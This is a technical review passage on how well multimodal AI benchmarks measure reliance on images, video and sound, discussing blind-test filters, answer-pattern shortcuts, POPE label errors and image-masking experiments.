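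That would explain why Gemini-2.5-Pro stayed at 68%. If both of its scores came from the four-option test, it must have got about 68% of the deleted questions right with images, compared with 66% without them. Images would have added almost nothing on those questions, yet with images it got 68% right on questions that no model had answered correctly without them. The same doubt applies to the MMMU-Pro mirage scores, which use the same figures.

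### How much of a sound benchmark luck deletes

Suppose a benchmark's text gives no hint of the answers, and three models guess independently among five options. Each is wrong 80% of the time, so all three are wrong on 0.8³, or 51%, of the items. B-Clean would delete the other 49%, which at least one model guessed correctly, even though every question needs its image. With four options it would delete 58%, and with ten options 27%.

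*DatBench* (2026), a project to clean up 33 visual datasets, gives the general formula 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M for the share of N-option questions that at least one of M models guesses correctly. It tested 27 models, so if one correct guess were enough to delete a question, guessing alone would remove 99.96% of a sound four-option benchmark.

Each of the three models in the B-Clean test got between 32% and 50% of the items right without images, so they were not just guessing. Their blind scores allow a better estimate for MicroVQA. If all three could answer the same text-sufficient items and guessed on the rest, about a quarter of the items would be text-sufficient and B-Clean would have deleted about 62% of the benchmark. If their successes were unrelated, it would have deleted 79%. It actually deleted 77%, which is close to the figure for unrelated successes, so the models mostly succeeded on different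 questions.

One likely reason is that the text of many MicroVQA questions rules out an option or two without settling the answer. If so, B-Clean deletes many questions that do need the image. The models may also have different knowledge, which would produce the same pattern. On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, the models' successes overlapped more. If their successes had been unrelated, B-Clean would have removed 82% and 85% of those benchmarks, but it removed 74% and 75%.

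Requiring agreement makes a filter much less sensitive to luck. The next table gives the share of a sound four-option benchmark that each rule would delete if all the models guessed. The last column is for models that pick an arbitrary answer to each question and repeat it every time.

| Rule for deletion | New guess each time | Same guess repeated |
|---|---|---|
| B-Clean: any of three models right | 58% | 58% |
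| MMStar: at least three of eight right | 32% | 32% |
| MMGist: five models right on average more than half the time, over eight tries each | under 0.1% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro: at least three of four right in most of ten tries | under 0.01% | 5% |

Repeated sampling removes almost all the effect of luck if models guess independently each time. It helps less if a model has a stable preference for one option, because ten identical answers are no more informative than one.

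### The remaining items count against the prior

Luck makes the benchmark smaller, but a different problem changes what it measures. The clearest example is GPT-5.1's result on the cleaned MicroVQA. With the images, it scored 15.4% (37 of 240 correct), below the 20% (about 48 correct) expected from random guessing among five options. A guessing model would do that badly roughly one time in twenty, so the shortfall alone is weak evidence, but it is unsurprising given how B-Clean selects items.

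A model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same text would score 0% on the cleaned benchmark, because B-Clean has deleted every question the model answers correctly without the image. If the model instead made a fresh guess each time, it would score about 20%. Chance level on the cleaned benchmark therefore lies between 0% and 20%, and a score of 15.4% may include some real use of the images.

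Filtering also lowers the scores of models that use their images. Among questions about the colour of sidewalks, for example, the filter deletes those whose answer is grey and keeps the rare one whose answer is red. When a photograph is blurry, it is reasonable for a model to rely partly on the fact that most sidewalks are grey, but a model that does so will do worse on the cleaned set than on sidewalks in general. The cleaned set over-represents questions on which the prior points to a wrong answer, much as VQA-CP does.

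As with VQA-CP, someone who knows how the cleaned set was made can use that knowledge to score higher on it. All three models answered every remaining question wrong without the image, so a person who has their answers can rule them out. If the models had guessed at random among five options, guessing among the options none of them picked would score 39% without any images.

Even with a perfect filter, a benchmark score would not show whether a model uses the image when the text is enough. If the filter deleted the 400 text-sufficient items from the earlier example, models A and B would each score 67% on the other 600. That score would show that both can use images when they have to, although only B also uses them on the deleted items.

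Asadi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They use the cleaned scores to compare the models that did the filtering, not as absolute measures, and advise against comparing them with the scores of other models. They also accept that some questions answerable without the image may remain, and that a high deletion rate doesn't necessarily mean a benchmark is poor. But they go too far in saying that no candidate model could answer the remaining questions without visual input, because each model failed only once and might succeed on a second try.

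### Training on the benchmark's own text

A blind run can also miss shortcuts, because it tests only what a model already knows. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure what a model could learn from the benchmark. They divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question's score comes from a model that was not trained on that question. Comparing these scores with the model's scores before training separates what it already knew from what it learned from patterns in the benchmark.

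| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The model gained most on VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, and on CV-Bench. Both use question templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that include them. Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training then added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, so an ordinary blind test would not have shown the difference.

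On MMMU, training added nothing by this measure, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. General knowledge therefore explains these correct answers better than patterns in the questions do. A stronger text-only model might still learn something from training that Qwen2-7B didn't.

To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote a separate filter for each type of question, based on how predictable the answers were. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions and compared this with removing the same number at random, a check that the B-Clean and MMGist studies lack. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on similar questions. After filtering, its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with the video from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left the gap at 12.4 on average.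 This is good evidence that the choice of questions mattered, at least for a model that had learned the benchmark's patterns. The gap hardly changed for the same model without that training.

The selection effect occurs here too. One filter removes questions about objects of typical size for their kind. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side and vary very little, so a model can get close to the answer from the text alone. After filtering, unusually sized objects make up more of the test, so knowing the usual size helps less than it does in real rooms. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new answer patterns, and they did not repeat their training test on the filtered set.

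Their results also depend on the model used to find shortcuts. They tried both Qwen2-7B and a simpler statistical program. Of the 1,132 questions that at least one of them selected for removal, both selected only 68. Part of the difference may come from how they ranked the questions. But when they replaced Qwen2-7B with another language model, only 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions were the same. They conclude that no single pruned set is correct.

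### Better filters

The simplest improvement is to delete an item only if models that can't see the image get it right clearly more often than chance, over several tries and with the options in different orders. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) deletes an item if its models' average score without the image is at least two-thirds. This rule and a filter for items that every model gets right together removed 30.0% of 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks, a far smaller share than B-Clean removed from its three benchmarks.

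Using open-ended questions also reduces lucky guesses. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) first discards yes-or-no and either-or questions, then applies the same any-model rule as B-Clean, using a white image. Models rarely guess the open-ended answers to the remaining questions, so few deletions should come from luck. *DatBench* made multiple-choice questions open-ended where it could, and average accuracy on AI2D fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The drop comes partly from fewer lucky guesses and partly from the loss of hints in the options.

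Researchers can also filter questions with models other than the ones they test. This keeps the benchmark from being built around the tested models' mistakes, although models with similar training data will share many of those mistakes. Readers need to know which models did the filtering. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of 2,876 questions, checks its questions without images and then uses models to remove the ones that are too easy. It doesn't name those models, so readers can't tell whether they include the ones it ranks.

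*VisualFLIP* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to the options with the original image and with random noise, and drops a question if they hardly differ, whether or not the model answers correctly. A question that the model can answer correctly from its prior alone can stay, as long as the image changes the probabilities. But the filter also drops questions that need the image if the model fails to use it, and a test of visual reliance should find those failures.

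### Knowledge that makes filters age

A filter can identify only the questions its models can answer without the image, and later models can answer more of them. The filter for MMMU-Pro used open language models from 2024. When Asadi and colleagues ran three newer models on the four-option version without images, the models answered 45% to 50% of the questions correctly. The 2024 models could probably have answered some of these questions too, because the filter kept questions that only one or two of its four models could answer.

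Filtering is likely to age worst on questions whose answers depend on general knowledge. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, and found that scores without visual input rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. Public benchmarks can also end up in the training data of later models.

Yuan and colleagues suggest filtering again periodically with newer models. But each round changes the test, so scores from different years are no longer comparable. Under B-Clean's rule, each additional model would also delete another quarter of the remaining items in a sound four-option benchmark through lucky guesses alone.

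It is also unclear whether researchers should delete questions that a model can answer from knowledge alone. A doctor who reads a scan usually knows the patient's age and symptoms, and these often point to the right diagnosis. Deleting such cases leaves a larger share in which the history is misleading. In MMGist, average scores on expert knowledge fell from 72.9% to 40.3% after filtering, while scores on visual logic fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%. The lower score for expert knowledge is a poor guide to how often a model would be right in ordinary work, which also includes the easier questions.

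Asadi and colleagues reply that the purpose of a multimodal benchmark is to measure visual understanding, and that a model with no image should ask for it. That is a good reason not to count questions answerable from text alone as evidence of vision. But a hospital choosing a system needs to know how it performs on the normal mix of cases as well as on those that depend on the scan. Benchmark makers can serve both purposes by keeping all the questions, labelling the ones that models answer correctly without the image, and publishing the two scores separately.

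Some items can also be rewritten. Chen and colleagues found one that asks for the capital of Nebraska and includes a map that isn't needed to answer it. They suggest asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, which still tests geography but also requires the map.

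## Video, audio and questions answerable from the image alone

Deleting the questions that models can answer from the text alone does not remove those they can answer from the image alone. These are also a problem, because a model can get them right without reading the question. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) looked for both kinds of shortcut in tasks where a software agent moves around a building.

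In Room-to-Room, the agent must follow written directions through photographs of real homes. In THOR-Nav, it must reach the fridge, microwave or garbage can in a simulated kitchen. At each step the agent receives its current view, the instructions, its previous action and a list of available moves. Thomason and colleagues trained versions of a standard model for each task with zeros in place of the view, the instructions or both. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended close enough to the target.

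| What the agent gets | Room-to-Room, familiar homes | Room-to-Room, new homes | THOR-Nav, familiar rooms | THOR-Nav, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 27.1 | 19.6 | 77.7 | 18.1 |
| No view | 23.0 | 22.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| No instructions | 21.2 | 16.6 | 35.6 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Random baseline | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

In new homes, the agent without visual input scored 2.5 points higher than the agent with it. Even the agent with neither input did slightly better than the random baseline, because routes in the training data have typical shapes. For example, they rarely turn left immediately after turning right. In THOR-Nav, the view mattered far more than the instructions, probably because there are only three possible targets.

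Each version had the same inputs in training and testing, so it had learned to work without the missing ones, whereas a model in an ordinary removal test may not have. The results show how well a model can do on these tasks with the remaining inputs, but not which inputs the full model relied on.

The results also depend on the training method. In the runs above, the agent moved along the correct route during training whatever it predicted. When Thomason and colleagues instead let the Room-to-Room agent follow its own predictions and corrected it afterwards, the full version reached 21.8% in new homes, against 13.9% without the view and 13.3% without the instructions. So the blind agent's earlier lead came partly from how the full agent learned. Still, the full agent's 21.8% is no better than the 22.1% the blind agent reached under the first method.

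The same study includes questions that a model can answer from the images alone. In Embodied Question Answering (EQA), an agent walks to an object and answers a question about it, such as what colour the bathtub is. Given the correct route, the full model answered 64.0% of the questions correctly. A version given only the question scored 48.8%, and one given only the last few views scored 44.2%. Always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. The image-only version could pick out striking colours and the type of room, which narrow down the likely questions.

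Another benchmark, IQUAD V1, largely avoids this. Its makers arranged the objects in each scene at random so that neither the question nor the scene alone would predict the answer. The question-only version of the model scored 41.7%, which is exactly chance, and the scene-only version scored 43.5%, while the full model scored 88.3%. Random arrangement is easy in a simulator but impossible with existing photographs.

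### Traces left by unanswerable questions

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when the picture lacks the necessary information. Researchers often make these unanswerable items by altering ordinary ones, and the alteration can leave a trace in one of the inputs. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, searched for such traces in three benchmarks. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the image or only the text of each item, recorded the model's internal state just before it would have started to answer, and trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict from that state whether the item was answerable.

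The reported result is an AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Test set | How its makers created unanswerable items | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTabMWP | Blanked cells in pictures of tables | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| MMIVQD | Paired questions with random images | 84.0% | 50.0% |
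| MMAAD | Removed answer options | 49.8% | 100.0% |

A model that declines to answer whenever a table has an empty cell would do very well on UTabMWP without reading the questions. Outside the benchmark, it would decline many questions about the filled cells. In MMIVQD, the replacement images came from different sources than the originals, so the probe could often identify them by their general look.

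The scores of 50% probably arise because the same question appears once with an intact picture and once with an altered one, which leaves a text-only probe nothing to learn. VQA v2 similarly paired each question with two photographs. But pairing prevents shortcuts only in the input that stays the same. If the makers create the second picture by editing the first, a model can use the signs of editing as a new shortcut.

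Like the text-only model trained on ReXVQA, the probes show that shortcuts exist, but they do not show that the models people test with these benchmarks use those shortcuts.

He and Chen's own test set, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs, so it has no blanked patches for a model to detect. A language model wrote questions about the photographs, including some that can't be answered from them. The researchers used a text-only probe to find questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, and kept the 8,357 of 30,386 that were hardest for the probe. Another model checked the 4,066 unanswerable ones against the photographs, and the researchers matched the 926 that passed with 926 answerable questions. On the 300 test questions, new probes were right 48.2% of the time from the text and 47.6% from the image, compared with 50% for guessing.

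That is a clear improvement on the older sets, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe that filtered the questions and the one that checked the result both read the internal states of the same model. A probe of a different model might find traces that both missed. The final probes were also trained on few examples. The UTabMWP probe was almost perfect even though that set has only 400 items, so an equally obvious trace in VAD-R would have shown up, but a subtle one might not.

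The wording of the prompt matters as much for these questions as it does when the image is missing. When He and Chen asked only the questions, eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the photograph could answer the question, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the commercial models 94.9%, but the commercial models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions.

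### Video

A question about a video can have more shortcuts than a question about a photograph. As with a photograph, the wording and the options may be enough to answer it. One frame may be enough, for example if the question is which sport people are playing. The subtitles may be enough if somebody in the video says the answer aloud.

Giving a model one frame of a video shows whether a question depends on events over time. If the score barely falls, the model may still be using what it sees, because many frames can contain the same cue. Giving it the question and subtitles without the frames shows whether the transcript is enough. A high score on this second test shouldn't count as blind accuracy, because the subtitles are part of the video's content.

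Asadi and colleagues ran the simplest of these tests, removing all the frames, on two of the six benchmarks in their Mirage study. Video-MME has 2,700 four-option questions on subjects such as sport and film, and Video-MMMU has 900 questions about academic videos. In the normal runs, the four models got up to 50 frames per video. Asadi and colleagues report that each model kept more than half of its usual score without the frames. As with the image benchmarks, that figure includes lucky guesses, which is a reason for some caution.

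Limiting the number of frames can also make a video seem less useful than it is. Fifty frames from an hour of video is one every 72 seconds, so a model can easily miss a short event.

Brown and colleagues' 2025 audit suggests that video benchmarks have different weaknesses. Predictable answers were much of the problem in VSI-Bench, but training a text-only model on Video-MME's own questions raised its score by only about 4 points. If the much larger models in the Mirage study did well on Video-MME without frames, they probably relied more on wider knowledge or memorised items than on simple answer patterns.

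None of these results show how many questions need more than one frame. Removing every frame doesn't distinguish a question about the colour of a car, which one frame could answer, from a question about which of two cars arrived first, which may need several.

### Sound

When a model receives both video and sound, the video may dominate. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models*, using CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips of 91 actors, with one of six emotions expressed in each clip. They asked two models that accept sound, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, to name the emotion from the face and voice together, from the face with the sound silenced, or from the voice with blank frames.

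Both models made much the same mistakes when given the face and voice together as when given only the face, but different mistakes when given only the voice. This was clearest in Gemma 3n, whose wrong answers from the voice alone were overwhelmingly "neutral". That tendency almost disappeared when it was also given the face. Kim and colleagues conclude that the video suppresses what the models take from the audio instead of combining with it.

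The pattern fits that explanation, but looking only at mistakes leaves out any clip that a model got right because of the voice. Comparing accuracy on each clip with and without sound would show how often this happens. The blank frames may also have affected the answers, since "neutral" is a natural default for a model that receives a video with no face in it. The prompt also changed with the input, asking about "face and voice", "face" or "voice", so the wording may account for some of the difference.

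CREMA-D would allow a stricter test. About ten people rated each clip in each form, so researchers can pick out the clips where hearing the voice changes what people perceive. If a model uses the sound, its answers should change more on those clips than on the others when the sound is added.

### Why a third input makes testing harder

A picture and a question can be tested separately or together, which makes three combinations. Video frames, sound and a question make seven, and adding subtitles makes fifteen. As with images, each missing input also needs to be tested with several replacements. If every input can be original, absent, blank or mismatched, each item has 16 versions with two inputs and 64 with three.

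Removing only one input at a time saves work, but it can completely miss a model's dependence on its inputs. Suppose a cook holds up two eggs and says "two eggs", and the subtitles repeat it. A model asked how many eggs the recipe needs could lose any one or two of these three sources and still answer correctly. Someone who removed them one by one would see no drop in the score and might conclude that none of them mattered. Other questions need two inputs together, such as whether a speaker's tone matches her expression. The model can't answer that if either the sound or the picture is removed, so adding up the two drops would count the same question twice.

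Adding a third input also complicates the theory. Williams and Beer's method divides the information from two inputs into four parts, and the information from three inputs into 18.

Few studies test every combination of inputs. The navigation agents in Thomason and colleagues' study took the view, the instructions and the previous action as their main inputs. All four versions kept the previous action, so the results can't show how much the full agent needed it. Thomason and colleagues recommend testing models once without vision and once without language. This is a sensible minimum for such tasks, and in 2018 many papers ran only one of the two tests.

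### When a model can read the image through a file

Removal tests depend on the researcher controlling what reaches the model, which is harder when the model can open files and run code. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a benchmark of 161 tasks on scientific images that lets models do both. One task is to give the weight range of the protein in one spot on a gel, an image in which how high a spot sits indicates the protein's weight.

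GPT-6 Astra enlarged the gel image and gave the correct range, 40–50 kilodaltons, by looking at it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also enlarged the image, but it then measured the positions of the reference bands in pixels and used code to calculate a weight of 48.7 kilodaltons. The code's output gave the model the answer as text. Claude had also looked at the gel, however, so the example doesn't show that the code would have been enough without vision.

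A model's tool-use record can help show where its answer came from. If the model answers correctly without opening the image, the text was probably enough. Opening the image many times is much weaker evidence, because the model may still misread it. Grok 4.7 viewed versions of the gel image 20 times and still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured from the printed label instead of the spot.

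Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, give more direct evidence that a model can identify a picture without using its visual input. They wrote out the colour values of the pixels in a small picture of a playing card as numbers in a text file. They left out the width and height, so nothing in the file marked where each row of pixels ended. They asked Astra what the file was and told it to use no tools except to read it. Astra replied that it was probably the jack of spades. In case Astra had tried a round number for the width, they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94, and it gave the same answer.

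The test used one card with a very familiar design, and Astra was more confident that it was a playing card than about which card it was. Astra also normally accepts images, so the result may not apply to models that have only ever handled text. But it does show that a model can sometimes get the information in a picture without receiving the picture as visual input. A blind test of a model with file access should therefore remove the image file and any copies, captions or descriptive file names, as well as leaving the picture out of the prompt.

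## Hallucination and perception benchmarks with damaged or edited images

Removing the whole image can show that a model needs it, but not which part the model uses. To find that out, researchers damage or edit part of the image instead. Much of this work uses POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph.

### How POPE works

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents POPE, a test designed to be more stable than the older CHAIR. In CHAIR, a model describes a photograph and researchers count the objects it mentions that aren't in the photograph. The result depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a brief description instead of a short caption, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

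POPE instead asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Li and colleagues took 500 photographs from COCO, whose annotators had marked the objects in 80 categories, and wrote six questions about each. Three are about objects in the photograph and three are about absent ones. The test has three versions, which differ only in how the researchers chose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any categories that are absent from the photograph
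- **Popular:** the absent categories that are most common in the whole collection
- **Adversarial:** the absent categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph

For a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse but no laptop, the question might be about a zebra in the random version, a car in the popular version and a laptop in the adversarial version.

In every version, InstructBLIP, the best model in the original study, answered yes for 93% or 94% of the objects that were present. Judging by its scores, it also answered yes for about 16% of the absent objects in the random version, 31% in the popular version and 45% in the adversarial version. All three versions used the same photographs, so the increase came from the choice of absent objects.

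A model can earn credit by answering yes whenever an object would fit the scene. It gets the questions about present objects right, because those objects nearly always fit. It also does well on the absent objects in the random version, because few of them fit. Only the adversarial version consistently penalises this strategy.

A habit of saying yes can also raise a model's score, because Li and colleagues use the F1 score as their main measure. F1 combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). MultiModal-GPT said yes to every question in two versions of the test. Its accuracy and precision were both 50%, but its recall was 100%, which gave it an F1 score of 66.7%. Tossing a coin would give an F1 score of about 50%, and always saying no would give zero.

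To check that the answers reflect what models perceive, Li and colleagues compared them with the same models' captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. This shows that the model is consistent, but not that it checked the image for each object, since the same scene could lead it both to mention a laptop in a caption and to answer yes when asked about one.

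### Errors in the labels

Some of POPE's official answers are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs and agree on each answer. Of the questions officially answered yes, 9.3% were about objects that were not there and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those officially answered no, 1.7% were about objects that were there and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most of the wrong yes labels involved look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, while the wrong no labels involved things that are easy to miss, such as a person in the background.

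Most of the label errors are yes labels for absent objects, so models that say yes to look-alikes score higher under the original labels. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO said yes to 1,439 of the 1,500 questions with the official answer yes, although the object was absent in about 140 of the 1,500. Since it said no only 61 times, it must have said yes to more than half of the absent objects, and POPE counted those answers as correct.

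Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. These are some of the results, averaged over the three versions:

| Model | Yes answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 with corrected labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3% (7) | 89.8% (16) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
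| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

The models that gave fewer "yes" answers moved up in the ranking, so small differences in score on the original POPE don't reliably show which model hallucinates less.

For strong systems, label errors can outnumber real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the picture. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of those answers counted as wrong. With the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right, 41 belonged to ambiguous questions, and 56 were still wrong.

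The corrected set is no longer balanced. About 56.8% of its answers are "no", so a model that always answers "no" scores about 56.8% instead of 50%.

### Damaging the whole picture

In *Seeing without Looking* (May 2026), Lan and colleagues used 300 POPE questions to measure how much of a picture a model needs to do well on the benchmark. In one experiment, they randomly deleted some of each picture's visual tokens. With 75% of the tokens gone, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3 points of accuracy, or about nine questions. Two larger models showed no steady decline.

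This doesn't mean a quarter of the picture is enough, because the vision encoder has already related the squares of the picture to one another. A token from one corner can therefore carry information about the rest. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also blacked out parts of the picture before it reached the encoder. They describe the results as similar, but accuracy fell much more. The table gives accuracy on POPE in per cent.

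| Model | Original | Half black | Three-quarters black | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 87 | 77 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 87 | 76 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 87 | 81 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 89 | 80 | 57 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B each lost 18 points when three-quarters of the picture was black, six times as much as when three-quarters of the tokens were missing. The encoder mixes information from different parts of the picture, which probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the missing tokens were scattered at random across the picture, whereas the black area was one block that could hide an object completely.

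Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls disproportionately little for such severe damage. The drop looks larger relative to the score a model gets without an image. Their "no image" condition used an all-black picture, and in a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", most models answered "no" to nearly every question about it. "No" is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions. If 50% is the baseline, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost about 40% of its advantage over that baseline when three-quarters of the picture was black.

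The average also doesn't show where the loss occurred. In the version with the "unknown" option, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about absent objects hardly changed (96% to 95%) when three-quarters of the picture was black, but its accuracy on questions about present objects fell from 92% to 61%. Some of the objects it still reported may have been in the part that stayed visible.

Lan and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked for free descriptions instead of yes-or-no answers, using pictures from another benchmark, AMBER. When three-quarters of the picture was black, the share of mentioned objects that Qwen3-VL-8B made up rose only from 6.8% to 9.8%, but it also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. With an all-black picture, it made up 76.6% of the objects it mentioned.

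### Removing the object itself

The most informative experiments changed only the object that the question was about. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose official answer was yes and edited the pictures in three ways. They blacked out the object's shape, blacked out a rectangle containing it, or had an image-editing model replace it with something else. The table shows the percentage of questions to which each model still answered yes.

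| Model | Original | Object black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Most of these models said no when the whole picture was black, so the question alone doesn't make them say yes. Their yes answers must come mainly from what remains in the picture, which is direct evidence of within-image redundancy.

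The blacked-out pictures overstate the problem, though, because they don't show that the object is absent. A black shape with the outline of a glove still looks like a glove. The rectangle removes the outline, but somebody who sees it over a baseball player's hand could reasonably guess that there is a glove behind it.

Replacing the object is a fairer test than covering it, because the picture then shows something else in the same place and the right answer is no. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes for 84% of the pictures with a black rectangle but only 34% of those with a replaced object. Many of its yes answers to the covered pictures may therefore have been guesses about what was hidden. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate fell only from 71% to 63%, so it seems to have relied much more on the scene. Only 117 pictures passed the researchers' manual check of the replacements, so each rate is uncertain by up to about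 9 points either way.

A model may have used an object in a picture even if it still says yes after the object is removed. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities of yes and no before the model answered. Typical odds in favour of yes were about 96 to 1 with the original picture, 9 to 1 with the object blacked out, 3 to 1 with the object replaced and roughly even with no picture. The object clearly contributed a great deal, but a test that records only the final answer would often have missed this.

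Lan and colleagues go further and argue that models represent the object only weakly even when it is visible. They asked the models for a list of likely objects and found that the object had a median rank of 85 among possible first words. But a list can begin with any object in the picture, or with a word such as "the", so a low rank for one object is not surprising.

A model can't answer POPE's questions without the image, which fits the high synergy estimates researchers have reported for the benchmark. But it can answer many of them from the general scene or nearby objects. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model uses the image, but much weaker evidence that it checks for the object named in the question.

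### Methods that rely on POPE scores

Token pruning reduces computation by dropping some of the visual tokens a model processes. Researchers often support a pruning method by showing that benchmark scores stay about the same, but this doesn't show that the method kept the right tokens, because randomly dropping three-quarters of them does almost as well on POPE. Researchers need to compare the method with random dropping at the same rate, preferably on tasks such as reading documents, where a small missing detail can change the answer.

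POPE is also a standard test for methods meant to reduce hallucination. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses it, and *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a larger version with 27,000 questions about photographs from three collections. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) states the usual assumption that higher accuracy on POPE means fewer hallucinations. Its extra training signal raised accuracy even in a model that had not trained on POPE-style questions, so the gain did not come only from familiarity with the format. But the score can't show whether the model got better at finding objects, at guessing from the scene, or at choosing when to say yes.

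Separate results for the three versions help a little. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) reports F1 gains of about 6 to 8 points over its baseline model, and the highest F1 in its comparison on all three versions. Its strong result on the adversarial version, where scene context is misleading, is encouraging, but a model could also raise its score there by saying yes less often. Reporting the share of yes answers, using the corrected labels and testing pictures with replaced objects would make it easier to tell whether that explains the result.

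### Blurring the part that matters

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured changes in a model's probabilities on a larger scale. The study, published in September 2026, covers six models and three perception benchmarks. These are POPE, MMVP (questions about basic visual details) and HallusionBench, which pairs original figures with edited ones. For each question, software located the relevant part of the picture and blurred it. The Visual Sensitivity Index is then

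VSI = KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)],

where P(w) is the probability that the model gives to w as its next token with the original picture, and Q(w) is the probability with the blurred one. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero if the blur changes nothing.

Zhang calls a question insensitive for a model if the index is below 0.05. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of the questions were insensitive, and Zhang concludes that the models did not use their visual input to answer them.

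A model may still be using the picture when blurring the relevant region doesn't affect it. On a set of 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to blurring the relevant region on 41.5%, but to blurring the whole picture on only about 6%. It therefore used the picture on nearly all of the questions, though it often didn't rely on the relevant region alone. Zhang treats the 6% as a check that not every blur produces such high insensitivity. The gap also fits what Lan and colleagues found, since the rest of a scene can often support an answer when one part is damaged.

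With this threshold, a question can also count as insensitive even if the blurred region contributed a good deal of evidence. Suppose a model that must answer yes or no gives yes a probability of 99% with the original picture and 92% with the blurred one. The index is about 0.05, right at the threshold, although the odds of yes have fallen from 99:1 to about 12:1.

A further problem with POPE is that half of its questions are about absent objects. The software still found a region to blur for more than 97% of POPE questions, so it must have picked something else in most of the pictures without the object. If a model correctly says there is no zebra, blurring a horse shouldn't change its answer. Questions like this could account for most or all of the 42% of POPE questions that were insensitive across the six models.

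Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave meaningless repeated text on 333 of the 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these responses from the accuracy figures but not from the sensitivity figures, so a model that gave such text both with and without the blur would look insensitive to it.

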